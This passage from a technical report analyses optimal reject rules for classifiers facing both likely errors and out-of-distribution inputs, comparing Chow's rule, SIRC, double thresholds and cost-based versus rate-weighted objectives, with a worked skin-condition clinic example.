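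We can't divide by $p_I(x)$ where it is zero. This could happen for a picture of a coffee mug, if the training distribution never produces one. Such an input has no true label, so $r(x)$ is undefined and the bracket reduces to $w_{out}\,p_O(x)$. If $w_{out} > 0$ and $p_O(x) > 0$, this is positive, and the selector should reject the input however confident the classifier is. If $w_{out} = 0$, the input doesn't affect the objective, so any decision is equally good. Where $p_O(x) = 0$ instead, $g(x)$ is zero and only the conditional risk matters.

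Franc and colleagues derived a rule of the same form in 2023, concurrently with Narasimhan and colleagues. They started from three objectives: one built from costs, one with limits on the two acceptance rates, and one with limits on precision and the ID acceptance rate. All three lead to a score $r(x) + \mu\,g(x)$ with a threshold $\lambda$. The resulting rules differ only in the values of $\mu$ and $\lambda$ and in how they treat inputs exactly on the threshold. In the notation above, $\mu = w_{out}/w_{err}$ and $\lambda = w_{rej}/w_{err}$.

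### Chow's rule and the likelihood-ratio test

If $w_{out} = 0$, the rule accepts $x$ when $r(x) < w_{rej}/w_{err}$. This is Chow's rule, with $w_{rej}/w_{err}$ as his threshold $t$. With 26 classes, the best label's chance of error is at most 25/26, or about 96%, so the rule never rejects an input if $w_{rej}/w_{err}$ is higher than that.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) writes Chow's rule as a threshold on a density ratio that is easy to confuse with $g$. This ratio compares the data distribution with an idealized version of it that puts more weight on low-risk inputs, and it contains no information about $p_O$. It falls as $r(x)$ rises, so a threshold on it makes the same decisions as a threshold on $r(x)$.

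If $w_{err} = 0$, wrong labels carry no penalty and the rule becomes $g(x) < w_{rej}/w_{out}$, which is the likelihood-ratio test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* applies to this problem, no other score rejects more OOD inputs at the same ID rejection rate, so no detector can have a higher AUROC than $g$.

A system that has to catch both likely errors and OOD inputs needs $w_{err}$ and $w_{out}$ to be positive. It also needs $w_{rej}$ to be positive, because otherwise rejecting every input would carry no penalty.

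### The rule as a straight line

Draw a plane with $r$ on the horizontal axis and $g$ on the vertical axis. Every input with $p_I(x) > 0$ is a point in this plane. The boundary between accepting and rejecting is the straight line

$$w_{err}\,r + w_{out}\,g = w_{rej},$$

which meets the horizontal axis at $r = w_{rej}/w_{err}$ and the vertical axis at $g = w_{rej}/w_{out}$. The selector accepts the points between the line and the origin.

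For example, if $w_{err} = 1$, $w_{rej} = 0.3$ and $w_{out} = 0.1$, the line runs from $r = 0.3$ on one axis to $g = 3$ on the other. The second and third rows below are for photographs A and B from the first section.

| Photograph | $r$ | $g$ | $r + 0.1g$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.03 | accept |
| A: ambiguous | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.46 | reject |
| B: confidently classified but unfamiliar | 0.02 | 50 | 5.02 | reject |
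| C: somewhat ambiguous and somewhat unfamiliar | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | reject |

The clear photograph is close to the origin. Photograph A is too far to the right, and B is far too high. Neither of C's values would be enough on its own to reject it. With the same $r$ but $g = 0.5$, its total would be 0.25 and the selector would accept it. The same is true with $g = 2$ and $r = 0.05$.

We can check the decision on C with an example. Suppose photographs like C make up 1% of ID inputs and 2% of OOD inputs, so $g = 2$. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels 20% of the ID ones. Accepting the whole group adds $1 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$ for wrong labels and $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$ for OOD inputs, or 0.004 in all. Rejecting the group adds $0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.003$, which is less.

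Raising $w_{out}$ lowers the upper end of the line and leaves the end on the $r$ axis in place. The selector then rejects more unfamiliar inputs, but its decisions on inputs with $g$ near zero hardly change. Raising $w_{rej}$ moves the line outwards without changing its slope, so the selector accepts more inputs, both familiar and unfamiliar.

### Why a single confidence score fails

In this plane, a threshold on $r$ alone is a vertical line, which fails to reject B, and a threshold on $g$ alone is a horizontal line, which fails to reject A. Narasimhan and colleagues tested whether cases like B are rare and real OOD inputs tend to get low class probabilities. They used a setting that seems to favour this outcome, where the OOD inputs belong to a class that was missing from the training data.

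Suppose there are ten skin conditions and the training data cover nine of them. If the true probabilities over all ten are $P(y \mid x)$, a classifier trained on the nine at its best learns

$$P_I(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(10 \mid x)}.$$

The division hides how likely the tenth condition is. Consider two photographs:

| | Condition 1 | Conditions 2 to 9, each | Condition 10 (unlisted) | MSP over the nine |
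|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Second photograph | 0.54 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The classifier gives both photographs the same nine probabilities, so any score computed from them is the same for both. The odds of the unlisted condition are 9 to 1 for the first photograph and 1 to 9 for the second, so $g$ is 81 times as high for the first. For a wide range of weights, the best decision is to reject the first and accept the second, but any MSP threshold either accepts both or rejects both.

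Narasimhan and colleagues turned this into a proof that no MSP threshold is safe. Let the listed classes be equally probable at every input, so that MSP is the same everywhere and any threshold accepts everything or rejects everything. If it accepts everything, make the unlisted class almost certain. If it rejects everything, make the unlisted class almost impossible. For any fixed limit on the probability of the unlisted class, the optimal rule then does the opposite of the MSP rule. (The printed proof has "accept" and "reject" the wrong way round, but the disagreement it describes is real.)

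MSP can even rank inputs backwards. In one of the paper's illustrations, four classes have bell-shaped distributions in a plane, and one class is missing from training. Inputs from the missing class get noticeably higher maximum probabilities than ID inputs. In another, two listed classes overlap in the middle of a line, and OOD inputs are spread evenly along it. Inputs far from the middle should be rejected as OOD, but MSP rejects those near the middle, where the two classes are hard to tell apart.

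Other scores from the classifier's output can fail for the same reason. The largest raw class output, before conversion to probabilities, was also higher for the missing class in the four-class illustration. Narasimhan and colleagues note that the gap between the two highest probabilities can also fail.

The best $\mu$ in the weighted sum $r + \mu g$ depends on the weights. If a method outputs one fixed score, the user can adjust only the threshold, and a score that is ideal for one choice of weights will generally be wrong for others. This is why the score $r + 0.2g$ did worse than a freely chosen $\mu$ in an experiment on artificial data by Franc and colleagues, even though it used the exact values of both $r$ and $g$. Franc and colleagues recommend that a method output two scores and leave both $\mu$ and $\lambda$ open.

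### Multiplying two scores instead of adding them

The best-known earlier way of combining two scores is SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, which Xia and Bouganis introduced in 2022. It combines a main confidence score $S_1$, usually MSP, with a second score $S_2$ that tends to be lower for OOD inputs:

$$C(S_1, S_2) = -\,(S_1^{max} - S_1)\,\big(1 + \exp(-b\,[S_2 - a])\big).$$

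The system accepts an input when $C$ is above a threshold. $S_1^{max}$ is the highest value $S_1$ can take. For MSP this is 1, so the first factor is one minus MSP, the classifier's own estimate of $r(x)$. SIRC multiplies this estimated risk by a penalty that is always above 1 and grows as $S_2$ falls.

In the 2022 paper, Xia and Bouganis tried two choices of $S_2$, both computed from the network's last layer of features. One is the sum of the features' absolute values. The other is the negative of the size of the part of the features that lies outside the directions in which ID data mainly vary. They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on ID data, and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation. With these settings, the penalty is 1.05 for an input with an average $S_2$, 2 for one three standard deviations below average, and about 21 for one six standard deviations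 below.

They chose this shape to protect the ranking of ID inputs. They assume that $S_2$ carries little information about whether the classifier is right on an ID input, so it should have almost no effect within the normal range. In plots of real data, they found that the straight boundary of a sum $S_1 + cS_2$ improved results on OOD inputs only by losing much of the separation between correct and incorrect ID predictions. They also tried the product $S_1 S_2$. Adding a constant to $S_2$ changed the product completely, and it separated correct from incorrect predictions poorly when $S_1$ was high.

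However, SIRC can't reproduce the optimal rule, even with perfect inputs. Let $S_1$ be $1 - r$ and $S_2$ be $-g$, and write the acceptance condition as $-C < T$ for some positive $T$. The boundary in the plane of $r$ and $g$ is then

$$r = \frac{T}{1 + \exp(b\,[g + a])}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve, and no choice of $a$ and $b$ makes it straight. It also never reaches the vertical axis, because when $r = 0$ the product is zero whatever the penalty, and SIRC accepts the input however large $g$ is. The optimal rule's straight line meets the vertical axis at $g = w_{rej}/w_{out}$, and the rule rejects everything above that point.

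The problem remains when $r$ is small but not zero. Photograph B has an estimated risk of 0.02, so with $T = 0.3$ and the standard settings, SIRC rejects it only if the penalty is above 15. This requires $S_2$ to be about 5.6 standard deviations below its ID average. If the classifier were more confident and the estimated risk were 0.0001, $S_2$ would have to be about 11 standard deviations below. So SIRC requires the lowest $S_2$ to reject unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels with great confidence, even though a second score is most needed for these inputs.

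Narasimhan and colleagues also point out that the optimal rule doesn't have SIRC's form, even under the slightly different objective that Xia and Bouganis used. But the middle part of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so if most of the difficult inputs lie there, the two rules will agree on nearly all of them.

Researchers continue to propose products. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026), in *GPify*, multiply a classifier's confidence by a measure of how typical the input is. They first fit a model of $p_I$ to the network's features, then compute the fraction $F(x)$ of ID samples whose density is no higher than that of $x$. With two classes and a probability $q$ for one of them, the adjusted probability is

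$$\tfrac12 + \left(q - \tfrac12\right)F(x).$$

An input less typical than every ID sample gets a probability of one half, even if $q = 1$. This avoids SIRC's blind spot at full confidence, but the boundary is still curved. Since $F$ depends only on $p_I$, it ranks inputs in the same order as $g$ only in special cases, such as when $p_O$ is uniform. The team mainly wanted a confidence value that users can interpret and did not set out to minimize an objective like $J$.

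### Two separate thresholds

A simpler approach is to set a limit for each score and accept an input only if it meets both limits, as in the double-scoring measures of Li and colleagues. In the plane of $r$ and $g$, the accepted region is a rectangle with one corner at the origin.

Suppose we put the two limits where the optimal line meets the axes, at $r < 0.3$ and $g < 3$. The rectangle contains every point that the optimal rule accepts, but also the far corner, where both values are fairly high. Photograph C is in that corner, so this rule accepts it. We could shrink the rectangle until it fits under the line, for example with $r < 0.15$ and $g < 1.5$. It would then reject C, but also a familiar photograph with $r = 0.25$ and $g = 0.1$, whose total of 0.26 is low enough to accept.

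Intermediate limits lead to both kinds of mistake. With $r < 0.22$ and $g < 2.2$, the system accepts C and rejects the familiar photograph. If it instead rejected some photographs like C, making up 1% of all ID inputs, and accepted photographs like the familiar one, making up another 1%, the ID acceptance rate would stay the same. The fraction of ID inputs that the system accepts and mislabels would rise by $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, and the OOD acceptance rate would fall by $0.01 \times 1.9 = 0.019$. With a weight of 0.1 on the OOD acceptance rate, the total would fall by 0.0014.

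Franc and colleagues used exchanges like this to prove their result for objectives with limits on the rates. They showed that unless a straight line separates the accepted inputs from the rejected ones, moving small amounts of acceptance between some inputs can improve the selector while keeping the ID acceptance rate fixed.

The rectangle's loss depends on how many inputs are near its far corner. If nearly all OOD inputs have a very high $g$ and nearly all ID inputs a very low one, the corner is almost empty and the two rules make nearly the same decisions. The loss is likely to be larger for near-OOD inputs such as unlisted skin diseases, where moderate values of $g$ are common.

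Separate thresholds have the practical advantage of depending only on how each score ranks the inputs. Replacing $g$ with $\log g$ changes the threshold's value but not the set of available rules. The linear rule needs scores on the right scale, because a straight line in $r$ and $\log g$ is a curve in $r$ and $g$. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce scores on the wrong scale.

### What happens when the scores are poor

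The proof that the line is best assumes exact values of $r$ and $g$. Real systems only have estimates, and many popular OOD scores, such as the sum of a network's features, aren't meant to estimate a likelihood ratio.

We can repeat the derivation for a selector that sees only two scores, $s = (s_1, s_2)$, instead of the input itself. Let $\bar r(s)$ be the average conditional risk of the ID inputs with those scores, and let $\bar g(s)$ be the density of those scores among OOD inputs divided by their density among ID inputs. The same steps then give

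$$\text{accept if}\quad w_{err}\,\bar r(s) + w_{out}\,\bar g(s) < w_{rej}.$$

This is a straight line in $\bar r$ and $\bar g$, but in terms of $s_1$ and $s_2$ it can have almost any shape. If $\bar g$ is low and flat over the normal range of $s_2$ and rises sharply below it, the best boundary is nearly vertical at high values of $s_2$ and bends at low ones, much like the boundary of SIRC. Xia and Bouganis found that a straight line in their two scores worked badly. This does not contradict the optimality of the linear rule, because their second score was not $g$.

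They also had no way to compute $g$. *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) explicitly assumes that nothing is known about the OOD distribution before deployment. The paper found that each second score helped with some kinds of OOD data but not others, so it extended SIRC to use several at once.

Narasimhan and colleagues show that using estimates in the linear rule increases $J$ by at most a constant times the sum of two average errors. One is the error in the class probabilities, and the other is the error in the probability that an input is ID when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. Good estimates therefore guarantee a nearly optimal rule. With bad estimates, the bound is too loose to be useful, and another combination of the same scores might do better.

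Franc and colleagues claim that the linear rule is the best available when it has reasonable estimates of $r$ and $g$. They explicitly don't claim this for the OOD scores in common use, and SIRC sometimes did better than the linear rule with those scores in their 2024 tests.

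## Why can a cost formulation leave the OOD share out?

The weights in the optimal rule multiply error rates measured within ID or within OOD data, so a clinic that chooses these weights directly doesn't need the OOD share. If it starts instead from a per-input cost, the harm that one mistake does on one photograph, it has to multiply that cost by how common ID or OOD photographs are to get the corresponding weight, and this brings in the OOD share.

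Researchers call both kinds of number "costs". To distinguish them, this report uses "rate weight" for a weight placed directly on a rate.

A small example with known distributions makes it easier to compare objectives. Suppose every photograph belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Fraction of ID inputs | Fraction of OOD inputs | $g$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
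| Ambiguous | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 0.08 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Very unfamiliar | 0.02 | 0.64 | 32 | 0.10 |

Every sensible selector accepts the clear group first. Which other inputs it accepts depends on the objective and, for some of the objectives below, on the OOD share.

### A cost for each mistake

The first objective is the expected cost of one input, which Franc and colleagues analysed in 2023. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a rejected ID input cost $C_{rej}$. Let $C_{out}$ be the cost of accepting an OOD input minus the cost of correctly rejecting one. (The second of these need not be zero. If accepting an OOD photograph costs 1 and a reviewer's time costs 0.2, then $C_{out} = 0.8$.) Up to a constant, the expected cost is

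$$(1-\pi)\left[\int p_I(x)\,r(x)\,c(x)\,dx + C_{rej}\int p_I(x)\,(1-c(x))\,dx\right] + \pi\,C_{out}\int p_O(x)\,c(x)\,dx.$$

This is the objective $J$ from the previous section with $w_{err} = 1-\pi$, $w_{rej} = (1-\pi)\,C_{rej}$ and $w_{out} = \pi\,C_{out}$. The same input-by-input argument gives the rule

$$\text{accept if}\quad r(x) + C_{out}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < C_{rej}.$$

Take $C_{rej} = 0.2$ and $C_{out} = 1$, and consider an input with $r = 0.05$. The rule rejects it once $g$ exceeds $0.15\,(1-\pi)/\pi$:

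| OOD share | $\pi/(1-\pi)$ | Reject when $g$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 14.85 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.15 |

The cut-off on $g$ falls by a factor of 99, although no cost has changed. The odds that $x$ is OOD are $\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}g(x)$, and in all three rows the rule rejects the input when those odds exceed 0.15, which is a probability of about 13%. Someone who knew each photograph's probability of being OOD could use that same cut-off whatever the share, but a system that has only $g$ needs the share to calculate the probability.

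In the example, the slightly unfamiliar group has $r = 0.05$ and $g = 3$, so the rule accepts it when the OOD share is 1% and rejects it when the share is 10% or 50%. The rule rejects the ambiguous group at all three shares, because a 40% chance of a wrong label is already worse than a rejection.

Franc and colleagues also point out that the costs in this objective often have different physical units, which makes them hard to put on one scale. A clinic would have to express a misdiagnosis, an hour of a dermatologist's time and a confident answer to a photo of an unrelated object, such as a coffee mug, in the same unit.

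### A cap on all rejections

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid a separate cost for rejections by limiting how many there can be. Let $E$ be the fraction of ID inputs that the system accepts and mislabels. Their objective is to minimize

$$(1-c_{fn})\,E + c_{fn}\,\rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-\pi)(1-\phi) + \pi(1-\rho) \le b.$$

The user chooses $c_{fn}$, the weight on accepting OOD inputs, and $b$, the largest fraction of all inputs that the system may reject. The first expression contains only rates, so the OOD share enters through the cap, which counts rejections of both familiar and OOD inputs.

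To see what this does to the rule, attach a price $\lambda$ to the use of the rejection budget and add it to the objective:

$$(1-c_{fn})\,E + c_{fn}\,\rho + \lambda(1-\pi)(1-\phi) + \lambda\pi(1-\rho).$$

The last term equals $\lambda\pi - \lambda\pi\rho$. The first part is a constant, and the second reduces the weight on $\rho$. Collecting terms gives a weight on rejecting ID inputs and a weight on accepting OOD inputs:

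$$c_{in} = \lambda(1-\pi), \qquad c_{out} = c_{fn} - \lambda\pi.$$

(An appendix to the paper also prints these two formulas the other way round.) The weight on accepting OOD inputs falls because rejecting one uses up budget that could have gone to another photograph. The rule is to accept $x$ if

$$(1-c_{fn})\,r(x) + (c_{fn}-\lambda\pi)\,g(x) < \lambda(1-\pi).$$

This is still a straight line in $r$ and $g$, but its slope and position both depend on the share. So does $\lambda$, since the user has to adjust it until the system meets the cap.

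In the example, let $c_{fn} = 0.5$ and let the system reject at most 20% of all photographs:

| OOD share | $\lambda$ | $c_{in}$ | $c_{out}$ | What the system rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | both unfamiliar groups and 62% of the ambiguous group |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 | both unfamiliar groups and 16% of the ambiguous group |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 61% of the very unfamiliar group |

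The user's $c_{fn}$ stays at 0.5 throughout, but the weight the rule puts on accepting OOD inputs falls from 0.50 to 0.01. Anyone who fixes $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ as if they were preferences also fixes an OOD share.

Narasimhan and colleagues say that the OOD share has to be estimated, for example by inspecting logged data, but they assume it is known in their experiments. They also report that their estimators were robust to how they set it. This is plausible when the operator tunes $\lambda$ on current traffic, because rejections can be counted without labels. In the example, the groups keep the same order at all three shares (in general the order can change too), so the operator could meet the cap by watching that count. The operator still couldn't prevent the change in what gets through.

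A limit on precision, the ID fraction of accepted inputs, also brings in the share. Franc and colleagues suggest such a limit as possibly more suitable than a limit on the OOD acceptance rate when the share is known. Solving the precision formula for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho \le \phi\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa_{min}}{\kappa_{min}}.$$

With an ID acceptance rate of 0.9 and a minimum precision of 0.95, this allows any OOD acceptance rate when 1% of inputs are OOD. The limit is 0.43 when the OOD share is 10% and 0.047 when it is 50%. So if the share rises from one month to the next, a precision target that any detector could meet at that ID acceptance rate may become unreachable for the detector in use.

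### Limits on the two acceptance rates

The third objective is to minimize selective risk subject to $\phi \ge \phi_{min}$ and $\rho \le \rho_{max}$, and it does not involve $\pi$.

Suppose the limits in the example are 0.9 for $\phi$ and 0.15 for $\rho$. Accepting the clear and ambiguous groups gives $\phi = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.12$, which leaves some room under the second limit. The best selector can therefore replace some ambiguous photographs with slightly unfamiliar ones, which the classifier labels more accurately. It accepts 93% of the ambiguous group and 14% of the slightly unfamiliar group. Selective risk falls from 0.083 to 0.079, and $\rho$ rises to its limit of 0.15. The calculation doesn't depend on how many OOD photographs the clinic receives.

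One practical drawback of this objective is that some pairs of limits cannot be met, as we saw with a selector based on $r$ alone. Another is that no formula gives the multiplier $\mu$ in the score $r + \mu g$. Franc and colleagues search for $\mu$ and the threshold together on a validation set, which must include known OOD inputs.

### A weighted sum with a floor

The objective that Franc and colleagues proposed in 2024 keeps the independence and avoids both drawbacks. It minimizes the SCOD risk, in which the rate weight $\alpha$ takes the place of a limit on OOD acceptance:

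$$\min\;(1-\alpha)\,R^S + \alpha\,\rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi \ge \phi_{min}.$$

At least one solution always exists, because a selector that accepts every input meets the floor $\phi_{min}$. We can also assume that the best selector accepts exactly a fraction $\phi_{min}$ of ID inputs. If a selector accepts more, randomly rejecting a fixed proportion of the inputs it accepts leaves its selective risk unchanged and can't raise $\rho$.

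With $\phi$ fixed at the floor, selective risk is $\frac{1}{\phi_{min}}\int p_I(x)\,r(x)\,c(x)\,dx$. The objective then has the form of $J$, with $w_{err} = (1-\alpha)/\phi_{min}$ and $w_{out} = \alpha$. Dividing one by the other gives the score

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,\phi_{min}}{1-\alpha}\,g(x).$$

The floor appears in the multiplier because selective risk is an average over accepted ID inputs. If the system accepts fewer of them, each wrong label counts for more in that average, and the OOD term counts for relatively less.

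The user knows $\alpha$ and $\phi_{min}$ in advance, and the floor $\phi_{min}$ determines the only remaining unknown, the threshold. With 2,000 held-out ID photographs and a floor of 0.9, the user computes $s(x)$ for each, sorts the scores and puts the threshold just above the 1,800th lowest. This step requires no OOD inputs, no estimate of how common they are and no class labels, as long as the photographs are known to be ID. Computing $s(x)$ still requires $g(x)$.

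With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a floor of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9. The four groups have scores of 0.11, 0.67, 2.75 and 28.9, and the selector accepts the first two. The next table gives the ID acceptance rate followed by the OOD acceptance rate for each objective:

| Objective | 1% OOD | 10% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input costs of 1, 0.2 and 1 | 0.83, 0.32 | 0.75, 0.08 | 0.75, 0.08 |
| At most 20% of inputs rejected | 0.81, 0.09 | 0.88, 0.11 | 0.99, 0.61 |
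| Limits of 0.9 and 0.15 | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.15 |
| Weighted sum, $\alpha = 0.5$, floor of 0.9 | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.90, 0.12 |

The last two rows are constant because those objectives use only rates measured within ID data or within OOD data. Converting these rates into numbers of photographs requires the share, so any objective that adds or compares such numbers across the two groups must include it. The weighted sum also adds an ID quantity to an OOD quantity, but the user chooses their relative weight directly. In the first objective, the relative weight is $C_{out}\,\pi/(1-\pi)$, which depends on the share.

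Franc and colleagues also consider replacing the floor on ID acceptance with a floor on total coverage, $(1-\pi)\phi + \pi\rho$, which is equivalent to a cap on total rejections. The constraint then depends on the OOD share $\pi$ again, and there is no longer a formula for the multiplier. Narasimhan and colleagues cover both cases with a general constraint in which the user sets a coefficient for each of the four acceptance and rejection rates. The cap has coefficients $1-\pi$ and $\pi$ on the two rejection rates, while a floor on ID acceptance has a single coefficient that doesn't involve $\pi$.

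### The share implied by the weights

Franc and colleagues present independence from the share as a notable advantage, because the share is unknown and often changes. But the user still has to choose $\alpha$, and we can work out what a given choice would mean in terms of per-input costs. The first and fourth objectives rank inputs identically when their multipliers are equal:

$$C_{out}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{\alpha\,\phi_{min}}{1-\alpha}.$$

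With $\alpha = 0.5$, a floor of 0.9 and $C_{out} = 1$, the odds are 0.9, so the implied share is $0.9/1.9$, or 47%. A user who picks $\alpha = 0.5$ because it looks neutral ranks photographs exactly as someone would who thought an accepted OOD photograph was as bad as a wrong label and expected nearly half of the photographs to be OOD. The table gives the implied share for other weights, with the floor still at 0.9:

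| $\alpha$ | Multiplier | Implied share if $C_{out} = 1$ | Implied share if $C_{out} = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 47% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 89% | 45% |

The multiplier fixes only the product of the cost and the odds, so many combinations of the two give the same ranking. In one of their proofs, Franc and colleagues translate their objective into per-input costs by setting the share equal to $\alpha$ and the cost of accepting an OOD input equal to the floor. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the share is 50% and the cost is 0.9, which again gives a multiplier of 0.9.

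We can also hold the share at its true value and calculate the cost the weight implies for each mistake. With a multiplier of 0.9, accepting one OOD photograph counts as much as 0.9 wrong labels if half the photographs are OOD, 8.1 if 10% are, and 89 if 1% are. When OOD photographs are rarer, accepting one raises the OOD acceptance rate by more, and because the weight on that rate is fixed, each acceptance counts for more.

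The floor also implies a rejection cost. In the example, the first objective selects the same two groups at a 47% share only if $C_{rej}$ is between 0.67 and 2.75. A floor of 0.9 therefore implies that rejecting an ID photograph is at least two thirds as bad as mislabelling one, compared with one fifth as bad in the earlier calculation.

Limits on the two acceptance rates also imply a share, though less obviously. In the example, the limits of 0.9 and 0.15 lead to $\mu = 0.13$, which gives the same ranking as the first objective at a share of about 11% if $C_{out} = 1$. The same limits would imply a different share for photographs other than the four groups in the example.

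So the weights replace a belief about the share, and the user gains a rule that no longer changes when the share does. A user with a rough idea of the share should still use it to choose $\alpha$. For example, if accepting an OOD photograph is ten times as bad as a wrong label and the share is probably between 5% and 20%, the matching values of $\alpha$ run from 0.37 to 0.74.

The two kinds of cost are easy to mix up. In their objective, Narasimhan and colleagues multiply $c_{fn}$ by the OOD acceptance rate. In the risk they report from experiments, they multiply $c_{fn}$ by the number of accepted OOD inputs and $1-c_{fn}$ by the number of accepted ID errors. The two weightings agree on their main test sets, which are half OOD. On a set with nine ID inputs for every OOD input, the reported risk would give the OOD acceptance rate only a ninth of the relative weight it has in the objective.

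### The case against rate weights

Mistakes harm individual patients, so the total harm depends on the number of mistakes, which the ID and OOD error rates alone don't determine. If only one photograph in a hundred is OOD, a rule that gives the two rates equal weight can do a lot of harm to the patients in the other ninety-nine.

We can measure this in the example. At a share of 1%, the per-input costs lead to a selector that accepts the clear and slightly unfamiliar groups, with an ID acceptance rate of 0.83. Now set the floor to 0.83 as well and keep $\alpha = 0.5$. The weighted sum then accepts the clear group and 53% of the ambiguous group, because it has a strong preference for photographs with a low $g$. Out of 10,000 photographs:

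| | Per-input costs | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| ID photographs accepted | 8,217 of 9,900 | 8,217 of 9,900 |
| Wrong labels on them | 188 | 465 |
| OOD photographs accepted | 32 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The weighted sum gives 277 more patients a wrong label and keeps out 22 more OOD photographs. This is worthwhile only if accepting an OOD photograph is at least 13 times as bad as giving a wrong label. It might be, if many of the unlisted diseases are dangerous, but the clinic should choose that ratio deliberately, not get it as a side effect of setting $\alpha = 0.5$.

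In the extreme case, a clinic never receives OOD photographs. The first objective then reduces to Chow's rule, but optimizing the weighted sum still sacrifices accuracy to guard against OOD inputs, because the sum doesn't include their share.

Reviewers also have limited time. The system rejects a fixed 10% of ID photographs and 88% of OOD photographs. For 10,000 photographs a day, it rejects 1,078 at an OOD share of 1%, 1,780 at 10% and 4,900 at 50%. A clinic that can review 2,000 a day runs out of capacity when the OOD share reaches about 13%. Narasimhan and colleagues give a related reason for capping total rejections. They consider the overall rejection rate more intuitive for a practitioner to constrain. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the choice depends on whether an application needs to accept a certain fraction of ID inputs or of all inputs.

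### What a drifting share does to the alternatives

A cap on rejections keeps the workload steady, but as OOD photographs become more common, a larger share of them gets through and patients are less protected. If half of all photographs are OOD and the system may reject only 20% of the total, at least 60% of the OOD photographs must get through, even with a perfect detector. In the example, 61% do.

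Limited reviewing capacity is a good reason to limit reviews, but not necessarily rejections. A clinic could reject 4,900 photographs, have dermatologists look at 2,000 of them and tell the other patients that the app cannot assess their photograph. With a cap on rejections, the system would label the excess photographs instead. A cap makes more sense when every rejection needs an immediate human decision and there is no safe default.

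Per-input costs have a different problem, because the selector is chosen for an assumed share of unfamiliar inputs and can do poorly if that share is wrong. The best selector for a share of 1% has an expected cost of 556 per 10,000 photographs at that share. If the share rises to 50% and nobody updates the selector, its expected cost rises to 1,840, compared with 700 for the best selector at the new share. Most of the excess comes from the slightly unfamiliar group, which the outdated selector still accepts.

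A clinic that can track the share closely would do better to minimize per-input costs, since those describe the harm it wants to prevent. If the share can jump before anyone notices, I find the case for rate weights stronger. The clinic can test a requirement such as "accept 90% of ID photographs and at most 15% of OOD ones" before deployment, and a classifier that meets it will still meet it if only the share changes. The clinic should still consider plausible shares when choosing the weights, and check how many patients each kind of mistake would affect.

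### Changes that the independence does not cover

A change in $\pi$ does not affect the last two objectives as long as $p_I$ and $p_O$ stay the same, but a change in either distribution can. A new mix of OOD inputs can change both the OOD acceptance rate of a fixed selector and which rule is best.

Suppose the clinic starts to receive more unlisted diseases that look like listed ones, so that the OOD photographs are 30% clear, 40% ambiguous, 20% slightly unfamiliar and 10% very unfamiliar. The selector with a floor of 0.9 still accepts the clear and ambiguous groups, so its OOD acceptance rate rises from 0.12 to 0.70, even if the OOD share stays at 10%.

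Recomputing $g$ for the new mix puts the slightly unfamiliar group ahead of the ambiguous one. The new best selector accepts all of the first group and 47% of the second. Selective risk falls from 0.083 to 0.052, but the OOD acceptance rate falls only to 0.69. Updating the rule can't restore the old performance because the new OOD photographs are harder to tell apart from ID ones.

Narasimhan and colleagues showed the effect with real images in 2024. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data and learned the likelihood ratio partly from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, on test sets that were half OOD. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD test images, the area was 0.221 when the OOD images in the training mixture came from the same collection, and 0.289 or 0.315 when they came from one of two general photograph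 collections. The mismatched mixtures were 90% OOD and the matched one only 10%, so a shortage of OOD examples can't explain the worse results.

The effect wasn't uniform. On Places365, a collection of scenes, training with one of the general collections gave 0.182, better than the 0.199 from the matched mixture. Training with the other gave 0.305. The larger amount of OOD data may have outweighed the mismatch in the first case. The results varied widely with the kind of OOD image used in training, even though the OOD share in the test set stayed at one half.

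Changes in the ID data matter too. Suppose a new phone camera makes a third of the clear ID photographs look slightly unfamiliar, and the threshold that used to accept 90% of ID photographs now accepts 65%. At an OOD share of 10%, total rejections rise from 17.8% to 40.3%. An operator who still assumed the old acceptance rates would conclude that the OOD share had risen to 39% when it was still 10%. With a fresh sample of known ID photographs, the operator could discover the mistake and reset the threshold. The conditional risk $r(x)$ may also need updating, because it depends on how common each listed disease is and on how well the classifier handles the new camera.

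In practice, these changes are likely to happen together. A news story that raises the OOD share probably also brings pictures of pets and household objects that were rare before. If the selector rejects those pictures easily, the OOD acceptance rate falls as the share rises. If a nearby clinic closes and sends over its patients with rare skin diseases, the share and the acceptance rate may both rise.

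## Can the rule be learned from in-distribution data alone?

The rule can't be learned from ID data alone with a guarantee that covers every kind of OOD input. ID data contain no information about $p_O$, so they can't determine the likelihood ratio $g(x)$. A method that uses only ID data has to assume something about OOD inputs.

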